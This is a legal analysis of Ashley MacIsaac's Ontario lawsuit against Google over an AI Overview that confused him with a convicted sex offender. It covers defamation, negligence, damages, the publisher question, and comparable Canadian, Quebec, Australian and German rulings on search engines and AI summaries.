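Google had not filed a defence as of May, but one may not have been due yet. In Ontario, a plaintiff has up to six months after filing a claim to deliver it to the defendant, and a defendant in the United States then has 40 days to file a defence. Without that document, Google's likely answers have to be inferred from the law and from its few public comments.

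### Defamation in the Overview itself

MacIsaac's basic allegation was that Google had defamed him in its own text. In an interview in Narcity's *Ashley MacIsaac files civil lawsuit against Google*, he contrasted the Overview with a search engine that passes on "somebody else's story". The statement of claim calls Google the "creator and operator" of the AI Overview.

MacIsaac had less to prove in defamation than on any other argument, because the court would have presumed that the summary was false and had harmed him, and he would not have had to show that Google was careless. Google would probably have replied mainly that it had not published the summary in the legal sense, because its software drew the content from other people's pages.

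Google could also have tried to end the case early. Ontario has had an anti-SLAPP law since 2015, aimed at suits that stifle public debate ("strategic lawsuits against public participation"). The defendant must first show that the suit arises from expression on a matter of public interest. The judge then dismisses the suit unless the plaintiff shows grounds to believe that his case has substantial merit and that the defendant has no valid defence. The plaintiff must also show that the harm to him is serious enough to outweigh the public interest in protecting the expression.

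The University of New Brunswick's *Professor Hilary Young reacts to SCC defamation decisions* (2020) calls these motions "a powerful tool for protecting speech on matters of public interest". One seems unlikely to succeed here. A performer's criminal record might be a matter of public interest, but a biography that attributes another man's convictions to him has very little value to weigh against the harm.

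A more technical objection was that MacIsaac may have missed a notice deadline. Ontario's Libel and Slander Act requires anyone suing over a newspaper article or a broadcast to send the defendant written notice within six weeks of learning about it, and to sue within three months. MacIsaac appears to have learned of the summary in the week of 15 December, so the notice period would have ended around the end of January, before he sued. The reports do not say whether he sent a notice.

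He probably did not need to. As Gilliland and Shapiro (2013) explain in *Case Law Canada Shtaif v Toronto Life*, the Ontario Court of Appeal found it difficult to say when the Act covers internet publications, because its drafters had print, radio and television in mind. The same court later applied the notice rule to a newspaper's website, in *John v. Ballingall* (2017). But the rule covers only newspapers printed and published in Ontario and broadcasts from Ontario stations, and an AI Overview does not closely resemble either. The ordinary two-year time limit probably applied, and MacIsaac was well within it.

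### Repetition by other people

MacIsaac also claimed that Google was liable for the "foreseeable republication" that led to the cancelled concert. Republication happens when someone else repeats a defamatory statement, and normally the person who repeats it is liable for doing so.

The Supreme Court of Canada described the exceptions in *Breeden v. Black* (2012). The newspaper owner Conrad Black had sued in Ontario over statements that an American company posted on its website and Canadian newspapers repeated. The court said the original author may be liable for a repetition if he authorised it or if it was the natural and probable result of the first publication. The University of New Brunswick gives the example of a post that is shared with a small group and then goes viral.

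This argument would have helped MacIsaac with a gap in his evidence, since it is unclear who at Sipekne'katik read the Overview and who only heard about it. He did not need to rely on republication for people who ran the search themselves, because Google's summary reached them directly. But if some residents complained because a neighbour had told them about it, or if the council acted on residents' reports, part of the harm came through repetition. The chief's message would not count as republication, since it went only to MacIsaac.

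Google could not have defended itself just by saying that it had not asked anyone to repeat the summary. Authorisation is only one of the two exceptions, and people who read that a convicted sex offender is about to perform in their community will naturally warn each other. A better defence would have been that the leaders cancelled the concert without calling MacIsaac, when one conversation might have saved it. But Google would have had trouble arguing that a quick cancellation was an unlikely response to a summary that mentioned a crime against a child.

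The reports name only Google as a defendant. The residents who passed on the warning in good faith could probably have relied on qualified privilege, because a band council has a proper interest in its community's safety, so MacIsaac would have had little to gain by suing them.

### Defective design

The claim's third argument, which did not depend on defamation, was that Google was "liable for injuries and losses arising from the AI overview's defective design". The claim also alleged that the company knew, or should have known, that Overviews had flaws and could contain false statements, and that it had not taken reasonable steps to protect people from the results.

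In Ontario, a claim over defective design is a claim in negligence, whereas in many American states the maker of a defective product can be liable without having been careless. An Ontario plaintiff therefore has to show that the defendant owed him a duty to take care, that it fell short of what a reasonable company would have done, and that this caused a kind of loss the law compensates. Under the Ontario Court of Appeal's decision in *Kreutner v. Waterloo Oxford Co-operative* (2000), he has to identify the design defect, show that it created a substantial likelihood of harm, and show that a safer design was available and economically feasible.

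Negligence is therefore much harder to prove than defamation, but it offered MacIsaac an advantage because it does not require publication. If a judge had decided that Google was not the publisher of the Overview, the defamation claim would have failed, but the negligence claim might have survived. The negligence claim would also have made Google's testing and internal error rates relevant, so MacIsaac's lawyer could have asked to see them.

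MacIsaac could easily have shown that Google knew Overviews contain errors, because Google says so on its help page. That knowledge alone would not have made Google negligent, just as it is not negligent to publish a newspaper knowing that some errors will get into print. The dispute would have been about what precautions Google should have taken. MacIsaac could have proposed a stricter identity check for criminal allegations, and Google could have responded with evidence of what it would cost.

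Google's notice advising readers to check what they read would not have helped the company much on this point. The person at risk was MacIsaac, not the reader, and he could have followed that advice and still lost the concert.

### Whether Google owed him a duty of care

The Canadian case closest to MacIsaac's is *Young v. Bella*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2006. Wanda Young, a social work student in Newfoundland, handed in a paper with an appendix in which a victim of sexual abuse described committing such abuse as an adult. She had taken the account from a textbook and left out the footnote. Her professor, Leslie Bella, mistook it for Young's own confession and, without asking her, took it to the director of the school, who reported Young to the child protection authorities.

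Young's name went onto a child abuse registry, and employers' concerns about the suspicions limited her job prospects. She did not find out for more than two years. York University's *Young v Bella* (2007) recounts that she then cleared up the misunderstanding within days, but her reputation was still damaged and she still had difficulty finding work. The jury found the defendants negligent, an appeal court overturned the verdict, and the Supreme Court restored it. Foster (2006) notes in *Young v Bella* that her defamation claim failed, but she received about $840,000 for negligence.

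*Young* closely parallels MacIsaac's case. In both, a passage about one person was mistaken for a fact about another, the supposed fact was a sexual crime, and the person falsely accused lost work. *Young* also shows that a negligence claim can compensate someone for income lost through a false accusation.

The difficulty is that the court based the duty of care on the relationship between professors and a student of their school, which gave each side rights and responsibilities towards the other. It declined to decide what would happen between "strangers linked only by the events surrounding a 'report'", which fairly describes Google and MacIsaac.

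*Shtaif v. Toronto Life* (2013) weakened MacIsaac's position. A group of businessmen sued a Toronto magazine for defamation and negligence over an article about them. The Ontario Court of Appeal threw out the negligence claim because the two sides had no earlier relationship and had spoken only in two telephone interviews. The court reasoned that if this were enough, nearly every defamation plaintiff could add a negligence claim. Gilliland and Shapiro conclude that negligence can accompany defamation only if the parties have a close enough relationship and the damages cover more than reputation. They expect most negligence claims over media publications to fail.

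MacIsaac had not even had a telephone interview. He could have argued that a company that writes a biography of a living person, and shows it to anyone who types in his name, should take some care to describe the right person. But the same argument would apply to magazines, which *Shtaif* protects. In May he called Google "a media company" that had published the accusation. That comparison helps his defamation claim, but the stronger it is, the harder *Shtaif* is to overcome. Ontario plaintiffs may plead conflicting arguments, and it was sensible to do so here, but MacIsaac was unlikely to win on both.

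### Whether negligence covers lost reputation and income

Even if Google owed MacIsaac a duty of care, Canadian negligence law restricts the kinds of loss he could recover. Courts readily compensate people for negligence that injures them or damages their property, but they are much more cautious about pure economic loss. *Supreme Court of Canada Clarifies Approach to Pure Economic Loss Claims* (Agarwal, Cameron and colleagues, 2020) describes this as lost profits, lost sales and reputational harm without any harm to person or property. Nearly everything MacIsaac lost fits that description.

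The leading recent case is *1688782 Ontario Inc. v. Maple Leaf Foods* (2020). In 2008 Maple Leaf recalled two meats that might have been contaminated with listeria, a dangerous bacterium. The sandwich chain Mr. Sub required its franchisees to buy those meats from Maple Leaf, and the franchisees sued Maple Leaf over the business they lost. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2020), the judges ruled that Maple Leaf was not responsible for the lost profits.

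The court split five to four. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's summary, Justice Andromache Karakatsanis, writing for the dissenters, thought Maple Leaf owed the shop owners a duty because it was their exclusive supplier under the franchise agreement. The dissent offers MacIsaac little help because he had no supply arrangement or other commercial tie with Google that could support a similar duty.

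Courts do allow recovery of pure economic loss in some situations, and McLennan Ross' *Supreme Court of Canada Revisits Pure Economic Loss* lists three:

- negligent misrepresentation, or negligent performance of a service
- the negligent supply of shoddy goods or structures
- relational economic loss, which mainly means loss that follows from damage to someone else's property

Misrepresentation seems a poor fit because it protects people who trust what the defendant tells them. The First Nation trusted the Overview, but MacIsaac knew it was false as soon as he saw it. The rule on shoddy goods mainly concerns the cost of removing a danger from something the plaintiff owns or uses, and relational loss has no obvious connection to the case.

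He might have done better to point to the fear he felt on stage. The Supreme Court held in *Saadati v. Moorhead* (2017) that a person can recover for mental injury caused by negligence without a psychiatric diagnosis, but the disturbance must be serious and prolonged, beyond the ordinary anxieties of life. The reported parts of the claim don't allege such an injury, and he would still have needed to establish a duty of care. Under the law at the time, the design argument would probably have failed even with good evidence about the design.

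### Aggravated and punitive damages

Aggravated and punitive damages made up two thirds of the money sought. MacIsaac alleged that Google's "cavalier and indifferent response" justified both. Google had not admitted responsibility or even that the statements were untrue, and it had not contacted him, apologised or made a full retraction.

The Supreme Court set the standard in *Hill v. Church of Scientology* (1995). In 1984 Morris Manning, a lawyer for the Church, told reporters outside a Toronto courthouse that the Church was bringing contempt proceedings against Casey Hill, a government lawyer, accusing him of misleading a judge and breaching court orders that sealed some of the Church's documents. The accusations were false. The jury awarded Hill $300,000 in general damages against Manning and the Church together. It also awarded $500,000 in aggravated damages and $800,000 in punitive damages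 against the Church alone. The Supreme Court upheld all the awards.

The court explained that aggravated damages require actual malice that added to the plaintiff's injury. In defamation law, malice includes spite and making a statement while knowing it is false or not caring whether it is true. The evidence against the Church was overwhelming. It had kept a file on Hill as an enemy, pressed on with an accusation it knew was unfounded, and repeated the libel the day after the jury's verdict.

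Nothing reported about Google comes close to this. By the time newspapers reported the story, searches for MacIsaac's name had stopped returning the accusation, and nobody has suggested that anyone at the company disliked him or knew the summary was false while it was online. His best argument for malice would have been that Google was indifferent to the truth, because it chose to run a system that it knew would sometimes make false statements about people, without checking the most damaging ones. Google could have pointed to its ranking systems and its limits on sensitive searches as evidence that it did care, even if they failed.

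The complaint about the missing apology is stronger as a point about decency than as proof of malice. A 2009 Ontario statute bars courts in civil suits from treating an apology as an admission of liability, so Google could have apologized to MacIsaac at little legal risk. Removing the text also did not correct it for people who had already read it. But the court in *Hill* listed the absence of an apology or retraction among the factors a jury may consider in setting general damages, and a judge could have considered Google's silence in setting those damages without finding malice.

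Punitive damages are even harder to obtain. In *Whiten v. Pilot Insurance* (2002), an insurer refused to pay a family whose home in rural Ontario had burned down. It accused them of arson, although the local fire chief and the insurer's own first investigator had found no sign of it. A jury awarded $1 million in punitive damages, an appeal court cut the award to $100,000, and the Supreme Court restored the full $1 million. The Supreme Court stressed that such awards are exceptional and require misconduct that departs markedly from ordinary standards of decent behaviour. The amount must be no more than is needed, on top of compensation, to punish and deter.

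*Whiten* also limits any argument that only an enormous award would get Google's attention. The court allowed that a defendant's wealth can matter where a smaller award would fail to deter, but it warned against treating wealth itself as a reason for punishment. MacIsaac would first have had to show that Google's conduct deserved punishment. Giving the press a few sentences and sending the victim no letter is poor behaviour, but it probably doesn't meet that standard.

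### The human spokesperson

MacIsaac argues in the claim that if a human spokesperson had made the same allegations on Google's behalf, "a significant award of punitive damages would be warranted", and that the company should not have less liability because its software made them.

The comparison to a human spokesperson works well for ordinary compensation. A company is liable for what its spokesperson says on its behalf, even if the spokesperson made an honest mistake, and MacIsaac's reputation suffered just as much from a machine's error as it would have from a person's. It would be strange if a company owed less because it had replaced its writers with software.

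The comparison to a human spokesperson works less well for punitive damages, because they depend on what the spokesperson was thinking. The company might well have to pay them if the spokesperson invented the convictions or announced them without caring whether they were true. If the spokesperson misread a news story about another MacIsaac and stopped repeating the claim within days, that would be a terrible mistake, but courts do not usually award punitive damages for mistakes.

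In *Hill*, a human spokesperson, Manning, spoke the false words at the press conference, but only the Church had to pay aggravated and punitive damages, because of what it knew and how it had treated Hill. A court would likewise have had to ask what the people who designed, released and supervised AI Overviews knew about such errors and what they did about them. MacIsaac's claim focused on Google's response after the event, but the better case for punishment, if there was one, rested on decisions the company made before December 2025. He would have needed Google's internal documents to make that case.

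### How the sum compares with Canadian awards

Plaintiffs have good reason to claim large amounts, and the figure in a statement of claim is not a forecast of what a court will award. Of the cases in the table, *Leenen v. CBC* (2000) concerned a medical researcher whose integrity the public broadcaster had attacked in a television programme about a heart drug. *Barrick Gold v. Lopehandia* (2004) concerned a man who posted a long series of accusations against a mining company online.

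| Case | General | Aggravated | Punitive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacIsaac's claim | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $1,500,000 |
| *Hill* | $300,000 | $500,000 | $800,000 | $1,600,000 |
| *Leenen* | $400,000 | $350,000 | $200,000 | $950,000 |
| *Grant v. Torstar* (jury award, later set aside) | $400,000 | $75,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,475,000 |
| *Barrick Gold* | $75,000 | none | $50,000 | $125,000 |

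The general damages MacIsaac wanted were high but not absurd. Prices in Canada have roughly doubled since the jury's verdict for Hill in 1991, so his $300,000 would be about $600,000 today. Hill's career also continued to go well after the libel, and an accusation of sexual crimes is at least as grave as one of professional misconduct. But newspapers and television carried the accusation against Hill across the country, while the number of people who saw the false Overview is unknown. The First Nation also publicly withdrew the accusation against MacIsaac within days.

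The case closest in subject is from Quebec in early 2026. National Post reported that the province's Court of Appeal had ordered Google to pay a businessman $1.5 million for continuing to index a link to false allegations that he had been convicted of child molestation, even after he sent the company proof that he had no such conviction. The decision rested on Quebec's Civil Code, which Ontario courts do not apply, but it shows that a Canadian court was willing to order Google to pay as much as MacIsaac sought for a similar accusation. MacIsaac's case lacked a period in which Google knew the accusation was false and kept displaying it.

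## Whether Google would count as the publisher under Canadian law

Google's best chance of defeating the defamation claim was to argue that it had not published the false summary. Canadian judges have accepted that argument for links and for the short extracts in ordinary search results. None appears to have ruled on a summary generated by a search engine's software, so both sides would have had to argue from cases about older technology.

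### Links to defamatory pages

The leading case is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Crookes v. Newton* (2011). Jon Newton ran a British Columbia website with commentary on free speech and the internet. In one article, he mentioned that Wayne Crookes had sued another writer for defamation, and he linked to the disputed material. One link opened an article directly, and the other led to a website where readers had to find the relevant articles themselves. Newton did not repeat the accusations or comment on them, but Crookes sued him, arguing that the links made Newton a publisher of the linked material.

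All nine judges ruled for Newton. Justice Rosalie Abella, writing for six of them, started from the traditional rule that any act conveying a defamatory meaning to another person counts as publication. Under that rule, anyone who posted a link would by default be liable for the contents of the linked page. She thought this would seriously restrict the flow of information online.

She treated a link like a footnote. It tells readers that something exists without conveying its content. Readers have to take a further step to see the material, and the person who posted the link doesn't control what they find. In her view, a link by itself is never publication, and the publisher of the libel is whoever wrote or posted the defamatory words. She made an exception for someone who presents the linked material in a way that repeats the defamatory content.

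Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin and Justice Morris Fish largely agreed, but they would also have treated a link as publication if the text around it adopted or endorsed the specific content it led to.

Justice Marie Deschamps rejected the blanket rule for links. She would have asked whether the defendant deliberately made the defamatory information readily available, playing "more than a passive instrumental role", and whether someone else then read and understood it. Newton's direct link met the first requirement because readers could reach the material with one click. Crookes still lost under her approach because she could not infer from 1,788 visits to Newton's article that anyone had followed the link.

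*Crookes* would probably protect Google from liability for the links beside an AI Overview. It is much less help with the text, because someone who searched MacIsaac's name could read the false claims that he had been convicted without clicking on anything.

### Extracts in ordinary search results

A snippet, the line or two of text that Google displays with a link, is closer to an Overview because it shows the reader some of the page's words. The main Canadian ruling on snippets is the Supreme Court of British Columbia's *Niemela v. Malamas* (2015). Glenn Niemela, a Vancouver lawyer, faced a long harassment campaign that included posts on the complaint site Ripoff Report. Searches for his name produced a snippet calling him "a scam artist" who steals from his clients. He sued Google over the snippets and the links.

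In *Niemela v. Malamas*, Justice Lauri Ann Fenlon dismissed the suit without a trial. According to Mondaq's *Right to be forgotten*, she relied on Canadian and British cases under which a company like Google is a publisher only if it acts deliberately, and she found that the search algorithm was only a "passive instrument". Cyber Libel Updates' *Niemela v. Malamas, 2015 BCSC 1024* (2015) quotes her conclusion that Google had "played the role of a facilitator" and could not realistically know which snippets its system produced.

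Niemela had also asked for an interim injunction, a temporary order before trial, to remove 146 web addresses from Google's results worldwide. Fenlon refused. Google had already agreed to remove them from google.ca, which about 95% of its users in Canada searched, and Niemela had waited two years before applying. The case therefore did not involve a company that ignored a complaint.

An Australian court was less protective of Google. Posts on the website Ripoff Report had accused Janice Duffy, a researcher, of stalking psychics, and Google's search results displayed extracts from them. In *Google v. Duffy* (2017), the Full Court of the Supreme Court of South Australia upheld a ruling that Google was liable as a secondary publisher, meaning someone who helps distribute another person's words, because it had left the material in its results after Duffy complained.

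The High Court of Australia moved closer to the Canadian position in *Google v. Defteros* (2022). Legal Matters Canada notes that the judges referred repeatedly to *Crookes*, and reads the decision as meaning that a search engine is not a publisher simply because it helps users reach other people's content. But George Defteros, a Melbourne lawyer, had sued over a newspaper article that Google's results linked to, not over the snippet. The ruling therefore left open how far Google is responsible for defamatory words on its own results page.

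The British Columbia and Australian rulings would not have bound an Ontario judge. *Niemela* is the most useful to Google, but it concerned words that someone else had written and Google had copied.

### The Quebec ruling of February 2026

MacIsaac sued in the same month that a Canadian appeal court first ruled on a search engine's liability for linking to a page it knew to be false. The plaintiff in that case, the Quebec Court of Appeal's *A.B. c. Google* (2026), was a real estate businessman whom the court called A.B. In April 2006, a dismissed employee of his New York firm falsely wrote on Ripoff Report that A.B. "was convicted of child molestation in 1984".

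A.B. discovered the post a year later when he googled his own name. A New York lawyer told him that the one-year limit for suing the author had expired and that American law protected Google. In 2009 the Royal Canadian Mounted Police certified that he had no criminal convictions. Google then removed the page from its search results in Canada, though the page stayed online. The link returned in 2009 and 2011, and Google removed it each time he asked.

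When the link came back in 2015, Google changed its position. In December it agreed to remove the title, the snippet and its stored copy of the page, but it kept the bare web address in its results. It later explained that it followed local law and that, after *Crookes*, a link alone was not defamatory. A searcher now had to enter A.B.'s name with certain other words to find the address. A.B. sued in March 2016.

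Justice Benoît Moore, writing for a unanimous panel of three, ruled against Google on 11 February 2026. He based Google's liability on section 22 of Quebec's 2001 information technology statute. Under that section, a search engine is generally not responsible for what other people do through its service. It may become responsible if it learns that someone is using the service for an illicit activity and does not act promptly to stop providing the service. Moore interpreted this as a duty to act on notice, and held that posting a defamatory statement is an illicit activity.

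The duty does not require Google to search for defamatory pages, and a complaint alone is not enough to require removal. Google must first be reasonably certain that the page is defamatory, which in some cases may mean waiting for a court ruling. Moore thought A.B.'s case left nothing to debate, because a person either has a conviction or does not. The same is true of the accusation against MacIsaac.

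The trial judge had awarded A.B. $500,000 in compensation, and Moore reduced it to $25,000. Google's only fault was leaving the bare link in place from 2015, but the trial judge had in effect included harm from earlier years. He had also started from A.B.'s own valuation of his suffering and reduced it, and the result greatly exceeded most comparable awards. There was no evidence that anyone had reached the post through Google since 2015. The $25,000 compensated A.B. for the psychological harm of knowing that the link might appear at any time.

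Moore also awarded $1.5 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge had refused. Quebec's Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms allows punitive damages when someone unlawfully and intentionally interferes with a protected right. The trial judge accepted that Google had believed in good faith that it was obeying the law. Moore focused on whether Google knew its refusal was harming A.B., regardless of what it believed about the law. Google had received letters about the harm since 2007, and it kept the link even after its own expert confirmed that A.B. was suffering psychologically.

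The court also upheld an injunction that keeps pages naming A.B. on two complaint sites out of Google's results, but only for users in Quebec. A.B. wanted it to apply worldwide and relied on *Google v. Equustek* (2017), in which the Supreme Court of Canada had upheld a worldwide order that Justice Fenlon made a year before *Niemela*. Moore distinguished that case because it concerned illegal sales by a company that had used stolen trade secrets. Countries disagree much more about how to balance reputation against free expression.

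A.B. had also asked for an order against any result that placed his name within 15 words of terms such as "child molestation". Moore refused, partly because the order might have hidden news reports about the judgment that cleared A.B. A similar order would have caused trouble for MacIsaac, because it would have removed the warnings in Google's summaries, which by May 2026 were telling readers not to connect him with the other man's crimes.

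### Why the Quebec ruling may carry little weight in Ontario

An Ontario court does not have to follow an appeal court in another province, though it may find the reasoning persuasive. Moore avoided the question that MacIsaac's claim raised, which is whether Google was the publisher. He explained that a common-law defamation claim depends on publication, while liability in Quebec depends on fault, meaning conduct that falls short of a reasonable person's. He then based Google's duty on a Quebec statute that has no counterpart in Ontario.

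Howard Winkler, the defamation lawyer National Post interviewed, also thought the decision might have little influence elsewhere because it depended on Quebec legislation. But Moore wrote that he was not suggesting the result would necessarily be different under the common law, and that the answer was "not at all obvious".

Lawyers will probably use that remark. The law firm Lenczner Slaght's *A Crack in Crookes* (2026) predicts that plaintiffs outside Quebec will argue that a company should be liable if it knows about clearly defamatory content and does nothing. Potts's *When a Search Engine Becomes the Publisher* (2026) more cautiously concludes that "at least in Quebec" companies can no longer rely on neutrality once they know about the content.

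Even in Quebec, section 22 might not have covered an AI Overview. Moore noted that it applies to intermediaries, which carry or point to other people's content, and not to those who create content. If Google created the summary, MacIsaac would have had to rely on Quebec's ordinary rules of civil liability and show that the company had been careless. In that respect he was better off in Ontario, where a defamation plaintiff does not have to prove fault.

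The interpretation of section 22 is disputed. The technology lawyer Barry Sookman argues that the section only describes when a search engine loses its protection, and that some other law must then make it liable. He contrasts the section's wording, "may incur responsibility", with that of another section, under which certain people are "liable for any damage". If he is right, the court should have decided whether leaving up the bare link was a fault under Quebec's Civil Code, which Moore expressly declined to do.

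The Supreme Court of Canada may yet settle this question. A.B. applied for permission to appeal on 10 April 2026, and Google applied for permission to cross-appeal on 14 May. The docket for *A.B. v. Google LLC* (2026), file 42289, listed no ruling on either application when the court last updated it on 30 June, and none appears to have followed since. Even if the court hears the case, it could decide it entirely under Quebec law.

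### The case for treating Google as the publisher

Winkler doubted that *Crookes* would have helped Google against MacIsaac. He told National Post that an AI Overview involves Google "reviewing content from the internet and publishing its own summary", and that it was "hard to imagine" the company could avoid being treated as the publisher. He hoped the case would go to trial because he thought its facts were well suited to establishing new law.

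Abella's reasons for protecting links support his view. A reader can see the accusation in the Overview without going anywhere else. Google can't edit a stranger's web page, but it can change or withhold its own summary. Her exception for someone who repeats the defamatory content would also apply to a company that put an accusation into its own text. McLachlin and Fish would also have readily found publication if the summary stated the convictions as facts about MacIsaac without attributing them to anyone.

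Google's position is weaker still because the false statement apparently had no other author. Abella could protect Newton and still leave Crookes someone to sue, since somebody else had written the articles. The pages about the other MacIsaac may have been accurate. If so, the fiddler had no complaint against the newspapers or websites that published them. The accusation against him would then have first appeared when Google's software combined information about the two men, and it would have no publisher if Google was not one.

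MacIsaac could also have proved that other people read the words, which Crookes and A.B. both failed to prove. The First Nation's written apologies would have met even Deschamps's requirement for evidence that somebody had received and understood the defamatory material.

### The case against

Google would have relied on *Niemela*. Nobody at the company chose the words about MacIsaac or read them before they appeared, and there are too many searches for anyone to have done so. If publication requires a deliberate act and ranking web pages is too automatic to qualify, Google could argue that generating a summary is too, because in both cases its staff build a general system and a user's search produces the particular words.

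Strict liability does not fully answer the argument. A newspaper can be liable for a statement it honestly believes, but its staff know they are printing it. Google did not know this statement existed, so Fenlon's point about knowledge applies to an Overview as much as to a snippet.

Her other point, that Google merely helps people find what others have written, is harder to apply to an AI Overview. A snippet reproduces part of a page, so Google can fairly attribute the words to the page's author. An Overview may contain sentences that appear on no page, which Google designed the system to write and chose to place above the ordinary results. Similarly, a credit bureau that sent lenders a report mixing up two customers could hardly deny publishing it just because no employee had read it first.

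Courts elsewhere have also hesitated to rule that Google isn't a publisher just because its output is automated. In 2012 the Hong Kong businessman Albert Yeung sued Google because its search box suggested "triad", meaning a Chinese criminal gang, after his name. Google argued that the suggestions came automatically from other people's searches. In 2014 the judge refused to end the case early and held that Yeung had a good argument that Google was the publisher. The ruling was only preliminary, but such suggestions are more like an Overview than snippets are, because the software puts the words together.

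The notice that AI responses may include mistakes would have added little to Google's defence. A warning does not stop words from reaching a reader, so it does not affect publication. Courts have long held people liable for repeating a rumour even if they call it a rumour. MacIsaac himself argued that "Small disclaimers aren't what people see when you type in a name".

If Google lost on publication, it could still have pleaded innocent dissemination. This defence protects people who distribute defamatory material without writing it, such as booksellers, libraries and newsagents. They must prove that they did not know about the libel, that nothing should have alerted them to it, and that they were not careless in failing to discover it.

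The English case *Vizetelly v. Mudie's Select Library* (1900) shows how a distributor can be held liable for libel. A large circulating library kept lending a book after the publisher had asked for copies back because it contained a libel. The request had appeared in trade papers the library received, but nobody there noticed it. The Court of Appeal upheld a verdict against the library because its owners had not shown that they ran the business with proper care.

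Google could truthfully say that it knew nothing about the accusation against MacIsaac. As with the design claim, the dispute would have been over whether Google took reasonable care, but here Google would have had to prove that it did. MacIsaac's lawyer could then have asked about the same safeguards and error rates without first establishing a duty of care.

But the defence was probably not open to Google, because it covers only people who pass on somebody else's work. A library that lends a book is a distributor, but if it cut pages out of two biographies and bound them together as the life of one man, it would have made a new book. Google would have had to persuade the judge that its summary was the work of the websites it drew on, although apparently none of them had accused MacIsaac of anything.

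An Ontario court would probably have treated Google as the publisher, because the existing cases protect companies that help readers find another person's statement, and the accusation against MacIsaac seems to have been new. But a judge who focused on the lack of human knowledge could have relied on *Niemela* to reach the opposite result. A Munich court faced a similar question under German law in 2026.

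### Liability from first display or only after notice

A court that found Google to be the publisher would also have had to decide when Google's liability began. The timing mattered to MacIsaac because he learned about the false summary only when the chief cancelled the concert, too late to warn Google.

If liability began when Google first displayed the summary, MacIsaac could have recovered for the cancelled concert and for the harm to his reputation among the people who had complained. If it began only after notice, he could not have relied on his best evidence of damage. The exact date Google learned of the error is unknown, but the accusation was disappearing from its results by 23 December, so Google can hardly have displayed it for more than a few days after learning it was false.

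Under a notice rule, a delay of a few days might not have made Google liable. In *Weaver v. Corcoran* (2015), a British Columbia judge considered defamatory comments that readers had posted on a newspaper's website. According to the Canadian Media Lawyers Association's *Weaver v Corcoran 2015 BCSC 165*, the judge held that the newspaper was not the publisher of the comments because it removed them within one to two days of learning about them. Google could have argued that it had acted about as quickly. An appeal court later ordered a new trial over the newspaper's own articles.

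The starting date can greatly affect the amount of compensation. A.B. had suffered from the accusation since 2007, but the court reduced his compensation by counting only the harm Google's refusal had caused him from 2015. The total was large only because Google had refused for years to remove a link it knew was harmful. MacIsaac could prove no comparable refusal, so a notice rule might have left him with a small award or none.

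Innocent dissemination would have produced a result between these two. Google would have been liable from the first display unless it proved it had taken reasonable care. If Google's precautions were poor, MacIsaac could have recovered damages for the concert even though nobody had complained before it was cancelled.

A notice rule makes sense when the defendant only links to other people's pages. A search engine cannot investigate billions of pages, and if it were liable before receiving a complaint, it might remove anything that looked risky, including true reports about powerful people. A complaint also identifies a specific page that the company can examine and de-index.

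The rule works less well for text that Google generates. Before anyone complains, Google can decide what kinds of statements its system may make about named people. A complaint also may not solve the problem, because a slightly different search can produce a new summary with the same mistake. Making Google liable from the moment a summary first appears would give it a reason to prevent such errors, though it might respond by showing fewer summaries about people, including accurate and useful ones.

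A notice rule also depends on victims finding out what Google has told others about them. If a promoter books someone else without explaining why, the victim may never learn there is anything to report.

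## May and June 2026: German courts rule on AI Overviews

While MacIsaac's claim was pending in Ontario, the Munich Regional Court I decided whether Google is responsible for an AI Overview that confuses one business with another. It ruled on 28 May in case 26 O 869/26 (LG München I, 2026). News agencies reported the ruling two weeks later, which is probably why *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) dates it to Friday 12 June.

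### The false summaries about two publishers

The plaintiffs were a Munich publishing house and a subsidiary that publishes under the name GeraMond. The parent company has twelve imprints and sells its books and magazines through an online shop, Verlagshaus24. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", the German word for a scam. On 20 January 2026 a search for that combination returned an AI Overview that began, in translation, "Yes, Verlagshaus24 (GeraMont Verlag) is known for dubious business practices".

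The text linked the publishers to two other companies, Medienverlag 24 and SEO Dienstleistungs-GmbH, and to "subscription traps", in which customers unknowingly sign up for paid subscriptions. Under separate headings, it listed the features of the supposed scam and advice for readers, such as refusing unjustified payment demands and consulting a lawyer.

A search on 26 January produced a different text with similar accusations. It gave Medienverlag24 as another name for the shop and described surprise bills for "Premium Gold" packages after telephone calls that many customers could not remember. Both summaries cited an article in which a law firm warned about another business and did not mention the publishers. The court did not examine how the software made the mistake, but the similar names suggest the same kind of mix-up as in MacIsaac's case.

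On 2 February the publishers' lawyer wrote to Google, by letter and email, demanding that it stop showing the text and sign an agreement to pay a penalty if the text reappeared. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address, and referred the lawyer to an online form. The publishers resubmitted the complaint through the form. On 10 February a search still returned much the same accusations. On 24 February Google asked for more information.

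Later searches for the same words returned a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company that appeared in similar contexts. Google's summaries about MacIsaac also changed from containing the error to containing a warning against it.

### Why the court treated the summary as Google's own statement

In German law, a person whose reputation is under attack can demand that those responsible stop, even if they were not at fault. Courts distinguish between direct interferers, who commit the violation themselves, and indirect interferers, who only contribute to it. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, treated search engines as indirect interferers. Search engines have to act only once someone alerts them to an obvious violation, because they cannot check every page they link to and people could hardly use the internet without them. A search engine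 loses this protection if a reasonable user would think it had taken responsibility for the content.

Google argued that it had only displayed other people's information automatically. LG München I disagreed and held that Google was a direct interferer. The Overviews evaluated the search results in their own words and under their own headings, rather than just listing links and extracts, and even answered the search with "Yes". The court held Google responsible for the output because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms.

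The court gave most weight to the summaries' claims that appeared in none of the search results. No linked page connected the publishers with the other companies or accused them of frequently changing names. The judges added that an ordinary results page would probably not have shown the law firm's article, and certainly not as the leading source, because the article had nothing to do with the publishers.

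The judges also rejected the argument that Google could not check what it displayed. A search engine can compare its own summary with the pages behind it without contacting anyone, though it cannot easily find out whether those pages are accurate, because it usually has no contact with the people who write them. The judges did not think AI Overviews were essential either, since ordinary links already make the internet usable.

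Google also relied on a 2013 autocomplete decision by the Federal Court of Justice, which held a search engine responsible in principle for its suggestions but required it to act only after learning of a possible violation. The Munich judges thought an Overview went well beyond autocomplete because it answered a question rather than suggesting one.

Their last argument was that the publishers would have no adequate legal protection if Google had to respond only to obvious violations. The publishers could not sue the websites behind the summary, because those websites had never accused them of anything, and Google would not have to remove a falsehood that took some investigation to establish. This argument is strong when an accusation first appears in an Overview, but weaker when an Overview repeats a false accusation from a web page, because the victim can then sue whoever wrote the page.

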